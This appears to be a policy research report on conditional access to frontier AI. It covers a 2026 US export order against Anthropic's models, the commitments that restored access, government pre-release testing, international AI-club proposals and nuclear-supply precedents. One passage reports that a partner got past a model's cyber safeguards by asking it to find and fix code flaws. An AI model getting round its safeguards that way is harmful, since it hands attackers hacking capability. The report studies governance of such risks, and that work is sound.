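BIS does this through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China and does not publish them. This letter was broader than earlier ones. The regulation concerns military intelligence in named countries, but the letter also covered people such as an accountant in Toronto.

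The harder legal question is whether a foreign customer who uses a hosted model has received an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might be trying to control. The government's case is clearest for the weights, but these never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only the company's foreign staff, some of whom might be needed to fix the flaw. The government could also argue that certain model answers are exports, since the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which may include tools for cyberattacks. Its case is weakest for remote use in general. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that members thought BIS lacked the power to control it.

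Harvard Law Review adds an analogy from ordinary software. Under BIS's rules, showing a program's source code (the version people write) to a foreign national in the United States can count as an export, but giving them the object code (the version a computer runs) does not. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a model's answers an export.

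In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, questioned the order. They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires, whether it had tested other models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to restore access. The last question matters most for conditional access, because a recipient needs to know the conditions in order to meet them.

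A customer brought the first known court challenge. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. The department lifted the order a week later, which made a ruling much less urgent. The government's power to issue another such order remains disputed.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Officials gave more than one reason for the order. In the letter, Lutnick cited the danger that military-intelligence agencies in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein relates that, by Sacks's account, Anthropic refused and the government issued the order as a last resort. Semafor's *US releases powerful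 Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) mentions another concern, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company.

These reasons call for different remedies. Better classifiers would address a bypass, while tighter control of the customer list would address diversion. Lutnick didn't say in the letter what would end the restriction, so Anthropic had to find out through daily talks.

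Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. It consisted mainly of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and it exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which the order did not cover. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over such a finding, new releases would essentially stop.

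Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter backing its position. By Anthropic's account, government researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Anthropic also said the government had given it only verbal evidence by the time of the order. On the public evidence, the technical case for singling out Fable was weak.

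The government still had some reason to worry. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using it as an unusually capable hacking tool, so officials could reasonably have treated even a minor bypass as a warning. If Anthropic did refuse to fix the bypass, they would also have had reason to object to its conduct. Earlier disputes make the officials' motives harder to judge. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. A government will find it harder to get others to accept its conditions if people can plausibly see enforcement as revenge.

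### The terms for restoring access

Lutnick restored access in two steps. On 26 June he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". He also recorded that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, but gave no further details.

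On 30 June Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick identified three commitments by Anthropic in his letter: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring the requirement back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

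The second half of that sentence made the arrangement a clear case of conditional access, with the government granting permission to the developer. But under the first half, Anthropic could keep every commitment and still lose access, which made the case weaker.

Anthropic paid part of the price immediately. It trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It then described four further commitments, which combined earlier work with new proposals:

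- Designated government partners would get expanded early access to major new models and their safeguards, with help from Anthropic's technical staff.
- Anthropic would tell the government quickly about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and a substantial amount of compute for joint research.
- It would work with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

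These are more informative than anything BIS asked of chip buyers. The government would learn what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and could test both itself. But the company wrote this public version, and Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms behind the 30 June letter are still undisclosed. Outsiders can't tell how many days early access lasts, how serious a bypass must be before Anthropic reports it, or what would count as a breach.

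The earlier worked example helps to explain why the government could obtain so much so quickly. In that example, a recipient with an outside option (O) of 5 would keep its word only if the yearly chance of detection and punishment was at least 17%. A developer that can't lawfully offer its best model to foreigners, and can't separate them from Americans, has almost no outside option for that model. If O is 0, the required chance falls to about 5%, so even a government that inspects badly can expect compliance.

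Foreign customers, by contrast, lost Fable for 18 days without having broken any promise, and could buy from another supplier next time. For them, the episode raised the chance that access would end regardless of their conduct, which makes it less worthwhile to keep burdensome commitments.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 before its general release. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, the company released the model to a short list of government-approved partners. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, also reports that OpenAI was asked to restrict the model to vetted partners.

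Mayer Brown quotes an announcement from a developer it does not name. The developer had shown the government what its models could do and, at the government's request, was starting with a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". It described this as a short-term step towards wider release while officials and developers worked out a repeatable process. According to Axios, OpenAI also said the government reviews were not sustainable.

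In this case the government learned about the model and its first users before the public had access. No order forced OpenAI to agree, but it did so two weeks after the government had taken a competitor's best models off the market. Delaying the release by several weeks was probably a smaller risk than having its own model removed.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary framework for developers and a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence, would use that process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

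Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The public may have to wait much longer. The developer can also work with the government to choose the partners.

Because the test is classified, a developer may not know whether its model is covered until it asks, and asking involves disclosure. The test also deals only with cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

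The order provides for confidentiality and protection of the developer's intellectual property, but it states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. If officials kept a model for 40 days or shared its details too widely, the developer would need some other legal basis for a complaint.

In May, Trump rejected an earlier draft that provided for a 90-day review. The Next Web describes that review as mandatory, while IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, describes it as voluntary. The signed order disclaims any licensing power and gives the agencies no new way to block a model, but it preserves the powers they already have under other laws. Lutnick could therefore use the export statute against Anthropic ten days later without breaching the order.

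The administration decided not to publish the framework itself. Some secrecy is easy to defend, since a detailed list of cyber tests could help developers train a model to pass them or help attackers learn what officials fear. That argument doesn't apply to the basic terms, such as what developers hand over, how long agencies keep it and who else may see it. Unless those terms are public, a smaller developer can't compare its treatment with OpenAI's, and a foreign government can't tell whether American tests would cover its own concerns.

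### The UK AI Security Institute

British and American testers both had access in the weeks before the Fable launch. The June order interrupted this kind of cooperation. Under the letter's terms, UK AI Security Institute staff who were not US citizens or permanent residents counted as foreign nationals, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to let them use either model. The exemptions of 26 June went to US institutions. For 18 days, an allied government's testers had no clear right to examine a model whose safeguards they had helped to test.

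In September 2026 US officials asked that American agencies test new models before the UK institute does. The order of testing hardly matters if both bodies receive the same model and exchange results, but it matters more when time is short. If a developer allows six weeks for outside testing and the US government uses its full 30 days first, the British testers would have 12 days left.

The developer may also fix problems during the first round. British testers would then examine a safer model, but they might never learn what the Americans had found, particularly if the results were classified. They would know less about how the developer's models tend to fail, and would depend on Washington or the company to tell them. The developer could avoid this by giving both bodies the same early version, or by sending the British a record of every change made after the American tests.

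After the request, Washington kept its special position in access to the most powerful tools. Under its October rules, Anthropic reviews every applicant for Specialized Access, including those from abroad, in partnership with the US government. Anthropic says it is also working with Washington to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and internationally. A power company in an allied country that applies for the top level of access may therefore be reviewed by a foreign government as well as a foreign supplier.

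### What governments, allies and the public learned

The US government gained the most information. It could test models and safeguards, receive reports of misuse, and see who the first customers were. It also learned from its dispute with Anthropic, because company engineers met officials almost every day and the two sides examined the Amazon report together. Some of this information came through existing testing agreements rather than the June order.

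Allied governments were guaranteed much less information. Since May, Glasswing partners have been free to tell foreign regulators about the flaws they find, but they don't have to. In its four commitments after the order, Anthropic promised information to US officials and mentioned no other government, although it hopes the commitments will offer a model for global coordination. Semafor reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. Several allies have since put more effort into their own AI models.

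The public learned a good deal about the June episode, mostly because the parties disagreed. The Commerce Department did not publish the first letter, but Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it on 16 June, four days after the order. Anthropic described the bypass, named the models that could match it, and set out its commitments. If the company had complied quietly, customers might have known only that two products had disappeared. Other governments and the public have little reason to rely on disclosure that depends on a dispute or a leak.

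A shared body could have received the Amazon report, repeated the tests on Fable and its rivals, and published a short finding on whether the bypass gave attackers anything new. That would have addressed the main factual dispute without revealing how the bypass worked. CAISI did some of this work, but it is part of the department that issued the order.

### Whether developers can refuse

The main argument for calling the American arrangements voluntary is that Executive Order 14409 contains no penalty for declining to take part. Developers were also sharing models with government testers well before June, and they benefit from doing so because officials may find flaws that they missed. Anthropic has gone further and said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear and transparent procedures.

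Spencer Fane argues that the framework is coercive in practice, because the government has shown that it will use export controls backed by criminal penalties. Lutnick's comments support this. When asked in September whether he trusted Anthropic's chief executive, he replied that the administration trusted the company. According to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), he said the company had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side".

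The risk of refusing depends on the developer. A company whose model is no better at hacking than those already on sale can probably decline without consequences. A company about to release the world's strongest cyber model risks more, because the government has a tool that can remove the product from the market in an evening and has used it once. Although the order itself imposes no duty, "voluntary" poorly describes that company's position.

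Taking part in government testing also does not guarantee permission to release. Anthropic let the government test Fable before the launch and, according to a person who spoke to Reuters, received its approval. It still lost access to its market three days after release. A developer that expects the same treatment whether or not it cooperates has less reason to show officials an unfinished model, especially one with flaws they might later use against it. The government could strengthen the incentive to cooperate by promising that developers who report a flaw will normally get a fixed period to repair it before the model is restricted.

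## Offering joint projects and shared benefits in return for oversight

BIS licenses chips to individual buyers, and developers set terms for individual customers. Several researchers have proposed a wider bargain, in which a group of countries shares AI technology and each member accepts oversight of its own AI industry. Countries would join to get the technology and lose access to it if the group expelled them. The five proposals compared below all come from researchers, and none has a government sponsor. Two government programmes, the American AI Exports Program and the Pax Silica partnership, share some features with these proposals, but both aim mainly to sell American technology and secure its supply.

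### What members would promise and receive

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a bargain with three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI at home under a common standard that covers only catastrophic risks. Those that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. All members would keep advanced chips and high-risk models away from non-members. The shared benefits compensate members for regulating, and the export controls stop non-members from undercutting them. The United States and its allies could impose these controls because, by O'Keefe's account, they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

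In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) ties access to chips more directly to regulation. An International AI Agency would monitor national rules on frontier AI and promote research and shared access. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that met the agency's standards could import state-of-the-art chips. Their regulators would require developers to report large training runs in advance, describe their security and share safety test results. The agreement would start with a registry that gives each chip a unique number, followed by random audits.

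*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify whole jurisdictions instead of individual companies. Certified countries could then ban imports of goods made with AI in uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews such ideas and proposes a conditional AI safety treaty. If a model exceeded a set amount of training compute, auditors would examine it and the developer's information security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. The treaty would put conditions on developing the model at all, whereas O'Keefe and Belfield put conditions on access to chips and other benefits.

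The most demanding plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes postponing AI that is much smarter than people at every cognitive task, possibly for decades. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and gather their chips in known places. They could keep using current AI applications. The MIRI Technical Governance Team adds other rewards, including time on the coalition's computers, technical assistance and help with costs for poorer members. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

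| Proposal | What members give | What members get | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Regulation of frontier AI, shared benefits, export controls | Chips, models and other benefits | International inspectors, fellow members, national intelligence |
| Secure Chips Agreement | National rules that meet an agency's standards | State-of-the-art chips | The International AI Agency |
| Jurisdictional certification | National oversight that meets international standards | Trade with certified countries | An international AI organisation |
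| Conditional treaty | Audits of large training runs, and a power to pause them | Assurance about other members' models | AI safety institutes |
| Superintelligence agreement | Limits on training and research, monitored chips | Supervised compute, current applications, help with costs | A technical body, plus the United States and China separately |

How much a small country gives up depends heavily on the number of operations at which regulation starts. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Ten H200 chips running at 40% of full speed would reach the lowest threshold in about three days, but reaching the highest in that time would take 100,000 chips. A low threshold could therefore bring university laboratories under inspection, while a high one would affect only large developers.

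### Who checks, and who learns the result

O'Keefe doubts that governments would let an international body regulate their AI companies directly. The body would instead set standards, and members would write them into national law. The body's inspectors and other members would check compliance, and powerful states would also use their intelligence services. Inspection reports would go to the body and peer reviews to fellow members, but a government may keep its intelligence to itself. A small member that gathers little intelligence would therefore depend on the inspections and reviews.

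Certification requires less disclosure, because a country deciding whether to sell chips to a neighbour needs to know only whether the neighbour is certified. The neighbour's companies do not have to share their secrets abroad. This makes the commitment less burdensome, but a public that saw only the result would learn little about what the certifiers had found.

Certifying a country also means trusting its government to police its own developers. O'Keefe warns that governments may be lenient with national champions, and that it may be harder to make them regulate their own AI projects. If one favoured laboratory broke the rules, the certifiers would have to choose between overlooking it and penalising every company in the country. Many would hesitate to penalise them all, so a breach is less likely to be punished.

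The conditional treaty relies on audits of the models themselves, and the available tests may not settle a dispute. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK institute's 2024 view that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. They also cite an argument that a model showing no sign of a dangerous ability in a test is probably safe in that respect, but a high score does not prove danger. For example, a model that answers biology questions well might still be useless to an amateur trying to make a weapon. A developer told to pause would make that argument, so the institutes would need stronger evidence than a test score.

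Under the MIRI plan, inspectors could visit within 24 hours if there were credible concerns. The United States and China would each keep the means to verify compliance independently, and would initially make up the executive council. Other members might learn only what the technical body or those two governments told them. The technical body could also change these members' obligations by adjusting the training limits at short notice, unless the council objected.

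### How outsiders are treated

Two of the proposals include import bans, which would work much like the tariffs in a climate club. The bans that Trager and co-authors propose would be hard to apply to ordinary goods because, once most manufacturers use AI somewhere in design or accounting, a full ban would cut off most trade with an uncertified country and hurt importers too. The MIRI team would ban imports of AI services from outside the coalition, which is a narrower and more believable threat.

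The proposed coalition would go much further against anyone who appeared to be moving towards superintelligence, whether a member or not. It would begin with sanctions, then use cyber operations, and finally seize or disable hardware. A member that wanted to leave would have 12 months to help neutralise its large chip clusters. It could not keep its chips, as a buyer could if a chip deal broke down. A cautious government might refuse to join on those terms.

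How well exclusion works also depends on which countries start the group. O'Keefe would build it around the United States and its democratic allies, and leaves open whether to admit others. If China succeeds in building its own chip industry, excluded countries could buy chips from it. Scher and colleagues would start with both the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. With China in the group, excluded countries would have almost nowhere to buy advanced chips, but the United States and China would have to agree first.

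### Which benefits also spread dangerous capability

O'Keefe suggests that members could choose among several benefits: subsidised access to models, help in adapting them, dedicated computing for running them, domestic training and cash. O'Keefe also warns that a member might break the agreement and keep shared chips or model weights.

Money is the shared benefit that spreads the least AI capability, because a government with cash still needs someone to sell it chips before it can train a model. The other members can also stop paying at any time. But the government could spend the money on a rival supplier's chips, so donors might want to pay for particular services instead.

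Hosting a model carries some risk, because a user may get past the safeguards or train another model on the answers. Sharing the weights is far riskier, because the recipient can remove the safeguards.

Shared compute is less risky if engineers limit the links between groups of chips, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. The chips could then run a model for a country's hospitals but would be little use for training a large one. Technical help also varies in risk, since showing a ministry how to adapt a model to a local language carries little danger, but teaching engineers to manage very large training runs gives them a skill that nobody can take back.

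The benefits that are easiest to withdraw also leave the recipient most dependent. A government that wants its own AI industry may value them less, especially when it can get capable models elsewhere. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration's export policy, gives an example in *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*. Transsion, Africa's largest smartphone company, built models from DeepSeek and Alibaba into its phones in 2025, so over 40% of African smartphone users get Chinese models by default. A club that offered those users' governments a subsidised chatbot in return for inspections would be competing with models already on their citizens' phones.

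### A joint laboratory as an offer

A group of countries could also offer a place in a shared laboratory. Belfield proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies that would train frontier models at highly secure sites. It would start with a pilot, grow if that went well, and then absorb other projects. Some proposals would make the laboratory compulsory. Scholefield and colleagues describe one by Miotti and Wasil in which only a multinational consortium could develop models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025, took about four times that many to train, so the consortium would have a monopoly on work that many companies already do.

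How much partners would see of each other's work depends on the design. If all of them could read the code, use the weights and attend the experiments, they would learn about a dangerous ability as soon as anyone did. No other scheme discussed here would give members so much information. They would also learn how to build the model, and would keep that knowledge if they left. A more cautious design would let most partners see test results and safety research, or run their own tests on site, while a small vetted staff handled the weights. The laboratory would still have to decide what to tell non-member countries.

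The Gulf projects keep the US and local partners' operations largely separate. Chavez describes how Microsoft runs its own cloud inside a data centre that G42 owns, under US licence conditions. Amazon is likewise to operate the cloud in a Saudi "AI Zone" that it is building with Humain for more than $5 billion. The host pays for much of the infrastructure and gets computing services, but it does not learn how the models work by owning the building. The separation also limits what the US government can see. According to Chavez, the assurance agreement between Microsoft and G42 appears to cover only the systems that Microsoft operates, and as of October 2025 neither Stargate UAE nor the Amazon project had a comparable public agreement.

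Leading developers have good reasons to refuse a shared laboratory. They can evidently raise the money for frontier training runs without foreign governments, as the America First Policy Institute puts the 2026 spending commitments of the five largest AI infrastructure companies at $660–690 billion. Belfield had expected rising costs to push developers towards a shared laboratory, since a frontier training run in 2030 might need hundreds of billions of dollars.

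Leading AI developers would contribute more knowledge to a joint project than they received. Suppose a leading developer expects to earn 60 by working alone and would get a fifth of the proceeds from a joint project. It would gain by joining only if the project were worth more than 300. A developer far behind might expect to earn only 5 alone, so with the same share it would gain from any project worth more than 25. The partners most eager to join would therefore tend to have the least to disclose. Governments may value a joint laboratory more than companies do, because an accident in a race to develop AI would harm their citizens, and they would probably have to press the leading developers to take part.

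### What the American AI Exports Program requires

President Trump created the programme in July 2025 by an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025). American companies form consortia that offer a complete package of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications, and US officials promote the chosen packages abroad. The programme had received 78 applications by July 2026, three times as many as officials expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026). In November the Commerce Department chose 33 consortia. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department now calls the technology "SI", for "super intelligence", and that companies can apply for single deals from 30 November without offering a full package.

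The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) placed the disclosure duties on the sellers. It required each consortium to give details of its members' ownership, its largest suppliers, the American share of its hardware and any hardware from companies in countries such as China. Applicants also had to describe their security measures and identify likely export-control problems, but they did not have to name end users they had not yet found.

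This information goes to US agencies and their contractors, and the public can see which packages the department has chosen. The call does not require the governments that buy these packages to disclose anything. It also does not require applicants to show that anyone has tested their models for dangerous capabilities.

The strictest conditions concern Chinese technology. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) explains that no Chinese company may join a consortium and that packages may not include Chinese open-weight models. The Commerce Department may also favour proposals that would draw buyers away from Chinese suppliers. A successful deal mainly gives the department a customer for American technology.

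Individual deals could still require more disclosure. The White House's AI Action Plan, as quoted in IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*, calls for exports that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". The America First Policy Institute wants packages to include location checks on chips, customer checks at data centres with more than 1,000 H100s, and evidence of what the chips are doing, all in a digital form that BIS could analyse. It suggests that some of this technology could also confirm that a data centre was running American models. This would give BIS more information, though part of the purpose would be to protect sales.

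The programme may also have little leverage. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Consortia that the department selects can expect priority in export reviews and help in finding federal finance, but they are not guaranteed a licence or a loan. A buyer that could get the same chips and models without the programme would lose only a faster review and perhaps a cheaper loan by refusing its conditions. The America First Policy Institute proposes to enlarge the offer by reserving about $75 billion of federal lending and investment capacity.

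### Pax Silica and access to chips

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to make the United States and its partners less dependent on adversaries for minerals and other parts of the AI supply chain. More than 20 countries have signed its declaration, which, according to the America First Policy Institute, affirms the importance of reliable supply chains. Affirming this does not require a government to open its data centres to inspection.

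The rewards have been modest so far. IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the department committed $50 million in foreign assistance and announced Pax Pass, a platform to ease the movement of valuable AI goods. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) describes a scheme launched in August to speed up this trade.

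In November ten members, including India, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom, signed a further statement, the San Francisco Declaration. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, says it is meant to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. The declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). If the members used these groups to compare evidence of smuggling, several governments would learn information that BIS might otherwise not share.

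Signing does not determine what access a country gets. In the same week, Singapore was one of five countries to face new licence requirements under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). American companies there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Qatar got much better terms. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement of 23 November to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028, with 100,000 for Qatar's national AI company and 200,000 for data centres that US companies run there.

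In return, Qatar accepted requirements on physical security, remote access and customer checks, which BIS will monitor. The department's announcement does not mention model testing, reports to other governments or Pax Silica. It links the deal to an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, including Qatari investment in the United States. As with the UAE, investment seems to have mattered more than disclosure or Pax Silica membership.

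### Whether export support discourages foreign regulation

Two instructions in the executive order could reduce oversight abroad. The Secretary of State is to help partner countries develop "pro-innovation" regulation that suits the deployment of American AI systems, and to analyse foreign rules that may make American products less competitive. The order does not specify what should happen to those rules, but the America First Policy Institute expects support for exporters to include "dissuading burdensome foreign regulation". Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg also emphasised policies for growth over restrictions when he announced Pax Silica's Declaration on AI Opportunity in June.

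A "pro-innovation" law could require developers to report accidents, and some regulation burdens companies without producing useful information. Neither the order nor the call for proposals makes weaker regulation a condition of buying a package, and there is no public example of a country repealing a safety rule to get one. The instructions set out what American diplomats should encourage, but they are not evidence that the diplomats have achieved it.

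Such deals could still weaken oversight of AI. Suppose a country requires developers to test powerful models and report the results to its regulator, then drops the rule to attract an American package. BIS would learn more about who uses the country's chips, which would improve security against China, but the country's own regulator would learn less about the models run on them. The United States could avoid this by stating that rules on testing and incident reporting do not count as trade barriers.

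### Would a country with modest AI capacity accept inspection?

A country might have 1,000 H200 chips, no frontier developer, and a government that mainly wants affordable AI for schools and hospitals. Such a country can already download Chinese models and rent computing abroad.

Such a country would probably accept Chips for Peace if the wealthy members kept their promises. O'Keefe would leave models without dangerous capabilities to national law, so inspectors would have little to examine. The country would benefit from subsidised models and computing, and it could help review richer members whose AI it uses but cannot test. But the wealthy members might not pay. O'Keefe notes that some developing countries think nuclear benefit-sharing fell short of its aspirations, and that arms control bodies often lack money.

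The Secure Chips Agreement offers the country less. To keep buying new chips, the government would have to set up a regulator for large training runs, even though nobody in the country carries them out. It might do so if it planned a much larger data centre or if the agency made certification simple for small countries. Otherwise it could keep renting computing power.

Whether a country with 1,000 chips would seek jurisdictional certification depends on its exports. If most of its customers are in certified countries, the threat to its trade could easily outweigh the burden of inspection, but if only a few small markets take part, it has little reason to apply. The conditional treaty would place almost no burden on it under a high threshold. If the threshold were 10²⁵ operations, all its chips would have to work on one model for more than nine months before the audits applied. Other members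 would gain little information from its signature, and they could offer it little extra for joining because it would benefit from safer foreign models whether or not it signed.

The superintelligence agreement would affect the country far more. If all its chips worked together, they would reach the threshold for monitoring in seven hours and the threshold for the ban in about a month. The MIRI team expects smaller countries to hesitate because monitoring is expensive relative to their economies, and suggests that richer members share the cost. The country would probably still join if the United States and China both did, since refusing would leave it without new chips. If China stayed out, a Chinese supplier might offer the country better terms.

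A country offered joint projects in return for oversight would much more readily accept a package from the American AI Exports Program or a place in Pax Silica. To get advanced chips it might have to secure its data centre and keep Chinese customers out, as Qatar agreed to do, but it would not have to let anyone examine its models.

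## Suspending access after a breach: the record in nuclear supply, aviation and finance

A supplier that discovers a broken commitment has options between ignoring it and cutting off all access. It can respond in steps, each harsher for the recipient than the last, and reverse them once the recipient complies.

| Step | Chips | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Name the missing report or chips, and the evidence that would settle the matter | Name the accounts and the suspicious activity |
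| Time to correct | Set a date for a recount or a corrected report | Set a date for checking or closing the accounts |
| Partial suspension | Hold the next shipment | Withdraw the most capable model, or limit requests |
| Full withdrawal | Revoke the licence, and stop repairs and updates | End the service |
| Restoration | Resume shipments after an inspection | Reopen the service in stages |

A mild penalty can deter better than a severe one if the supplier is more willing to use it. Suppose the recipient would lose 10 units from a full cut-off, but the supplier would lose so much business that it would impose one for only one in ten detected breaches. The recipient's expected loss per detected breach is then 1 unit. If the recipient would lose only 3 units from a held shipment, but the supplier would hold one for six in ten detected breaches, the expected loss is 1.8 units. The supplier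 still needs a harsher penalty in reserve, because a recipient that can manage without the next shipment will otherwise ignore the milder one.

Giving recipients notice and time to correct a breach also protects them from the supplier's mistakes. This is less suitable when waiting would allow more harm, for example when someone is using a model to attack a hospital. The supplier can then suspend access immediately and explain at the same time what would restore it. The Commerce Department failed to give that explanation in its June 2026 order to Anthropic.

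### Civilian nuclear technology in return for inspection

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, the members that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their nuclear material. These checks, known as safeguards, use accounts, cameras, seals and visits. The treaty recognises these members' right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members may export nuclear material only if safeguards will cover it. The findings go to a shared body, so a country can learn whether its neighbour has complied without relying on the supplier, though the public sees mostly summaries.

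Canada supplied India with a reactor on the condition that it be used for peaceful purposes, but the condition was vague about what counted as peaceful. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device using plutonium from the reactor. India called the test a peaceful explosion. Canada disagreed, suspended its nuclear cooperation and ended it in 1976, but by then India already had the reactor, the plutonium and the knowledge.

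The United States responded in 1978 by deciding to export only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those it had not supplied (Miller 2017, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*). The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their rules, adopted the same condition in 1992. This closed a gap that allowed a country to run an inspected foreign reactor alongside a secret one of its own. The chip conditions described earlier leave a similar gap, because BIS asks about data centres that receive American chips but not about those that run on Chinese ones.

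The United States obtained still more from the UAE. In a cooperation agreement that took effect in 2009, the UAE gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel on its territory, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require. These are the two processes that can produce material for a bomb. If the United States gives another country in the Middle East better terms, the UAE can ask to renegotiate. Such a clause makes it easier to accept a strict condition early, but it works only if the terms are public. G42 and Humain could not use one for chips unless each knew what the other had agreed to report.

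In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception to its rules and let members sell nuclear technology to India, which had nuclear weapons and kept its military facilities closed to inspectors. India agreed to open a list of civilian reactors to the IAEA and reaffirmed its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. The exception implemented a 2005 agreement between President Bush and Prime Minister Singh. Fuhrmann, in *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), attributes that agreement to Washington's wish for a partner against China's rising power, and notes that it undermined the norm that a country must legally renounce nuclear weapons before receiving nuclear technology. The IAEA gained access to more reactors, but countries that had given up nuclear weapons to qualify for supply could see that a sufficiently important country might not have to.

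### The dispute over civilian nuclear aid

Access can give a recipient the ability that its commitments are meant to control. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested whether this had happened using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk. Fuhrmann argues that aid creates both technical knowledge and a group of officials and scientists who may later favour a weapon.

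Miller studied countries with nuclear power stations rather than countries with cooperation agreements. This matters because more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor. Miller tracked countries yearly from 1954 to 2000 and recorded when they began pursuing nuclear weapons. Among those that did, Miller also compared how well US intelligence judged their progress and how often the United States imposed sanctions.

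| | No nuclear energy programme | Nuclear energy programme |
|---|---|---|
| Started pursuing a weapon, per year (operating reactors only) | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| Started pursuing a weapon, per year (including reactors under construction) | 0.20% | 0.51% |
| US intelligence underestimated the weapons programme | 51.5% of assessments | 14.8% |
| US intelligence overestimated it | 15.2% of assessments | 48.1% |
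| Faced US sanctions, per year of pursuit | 8.9% | 29% |

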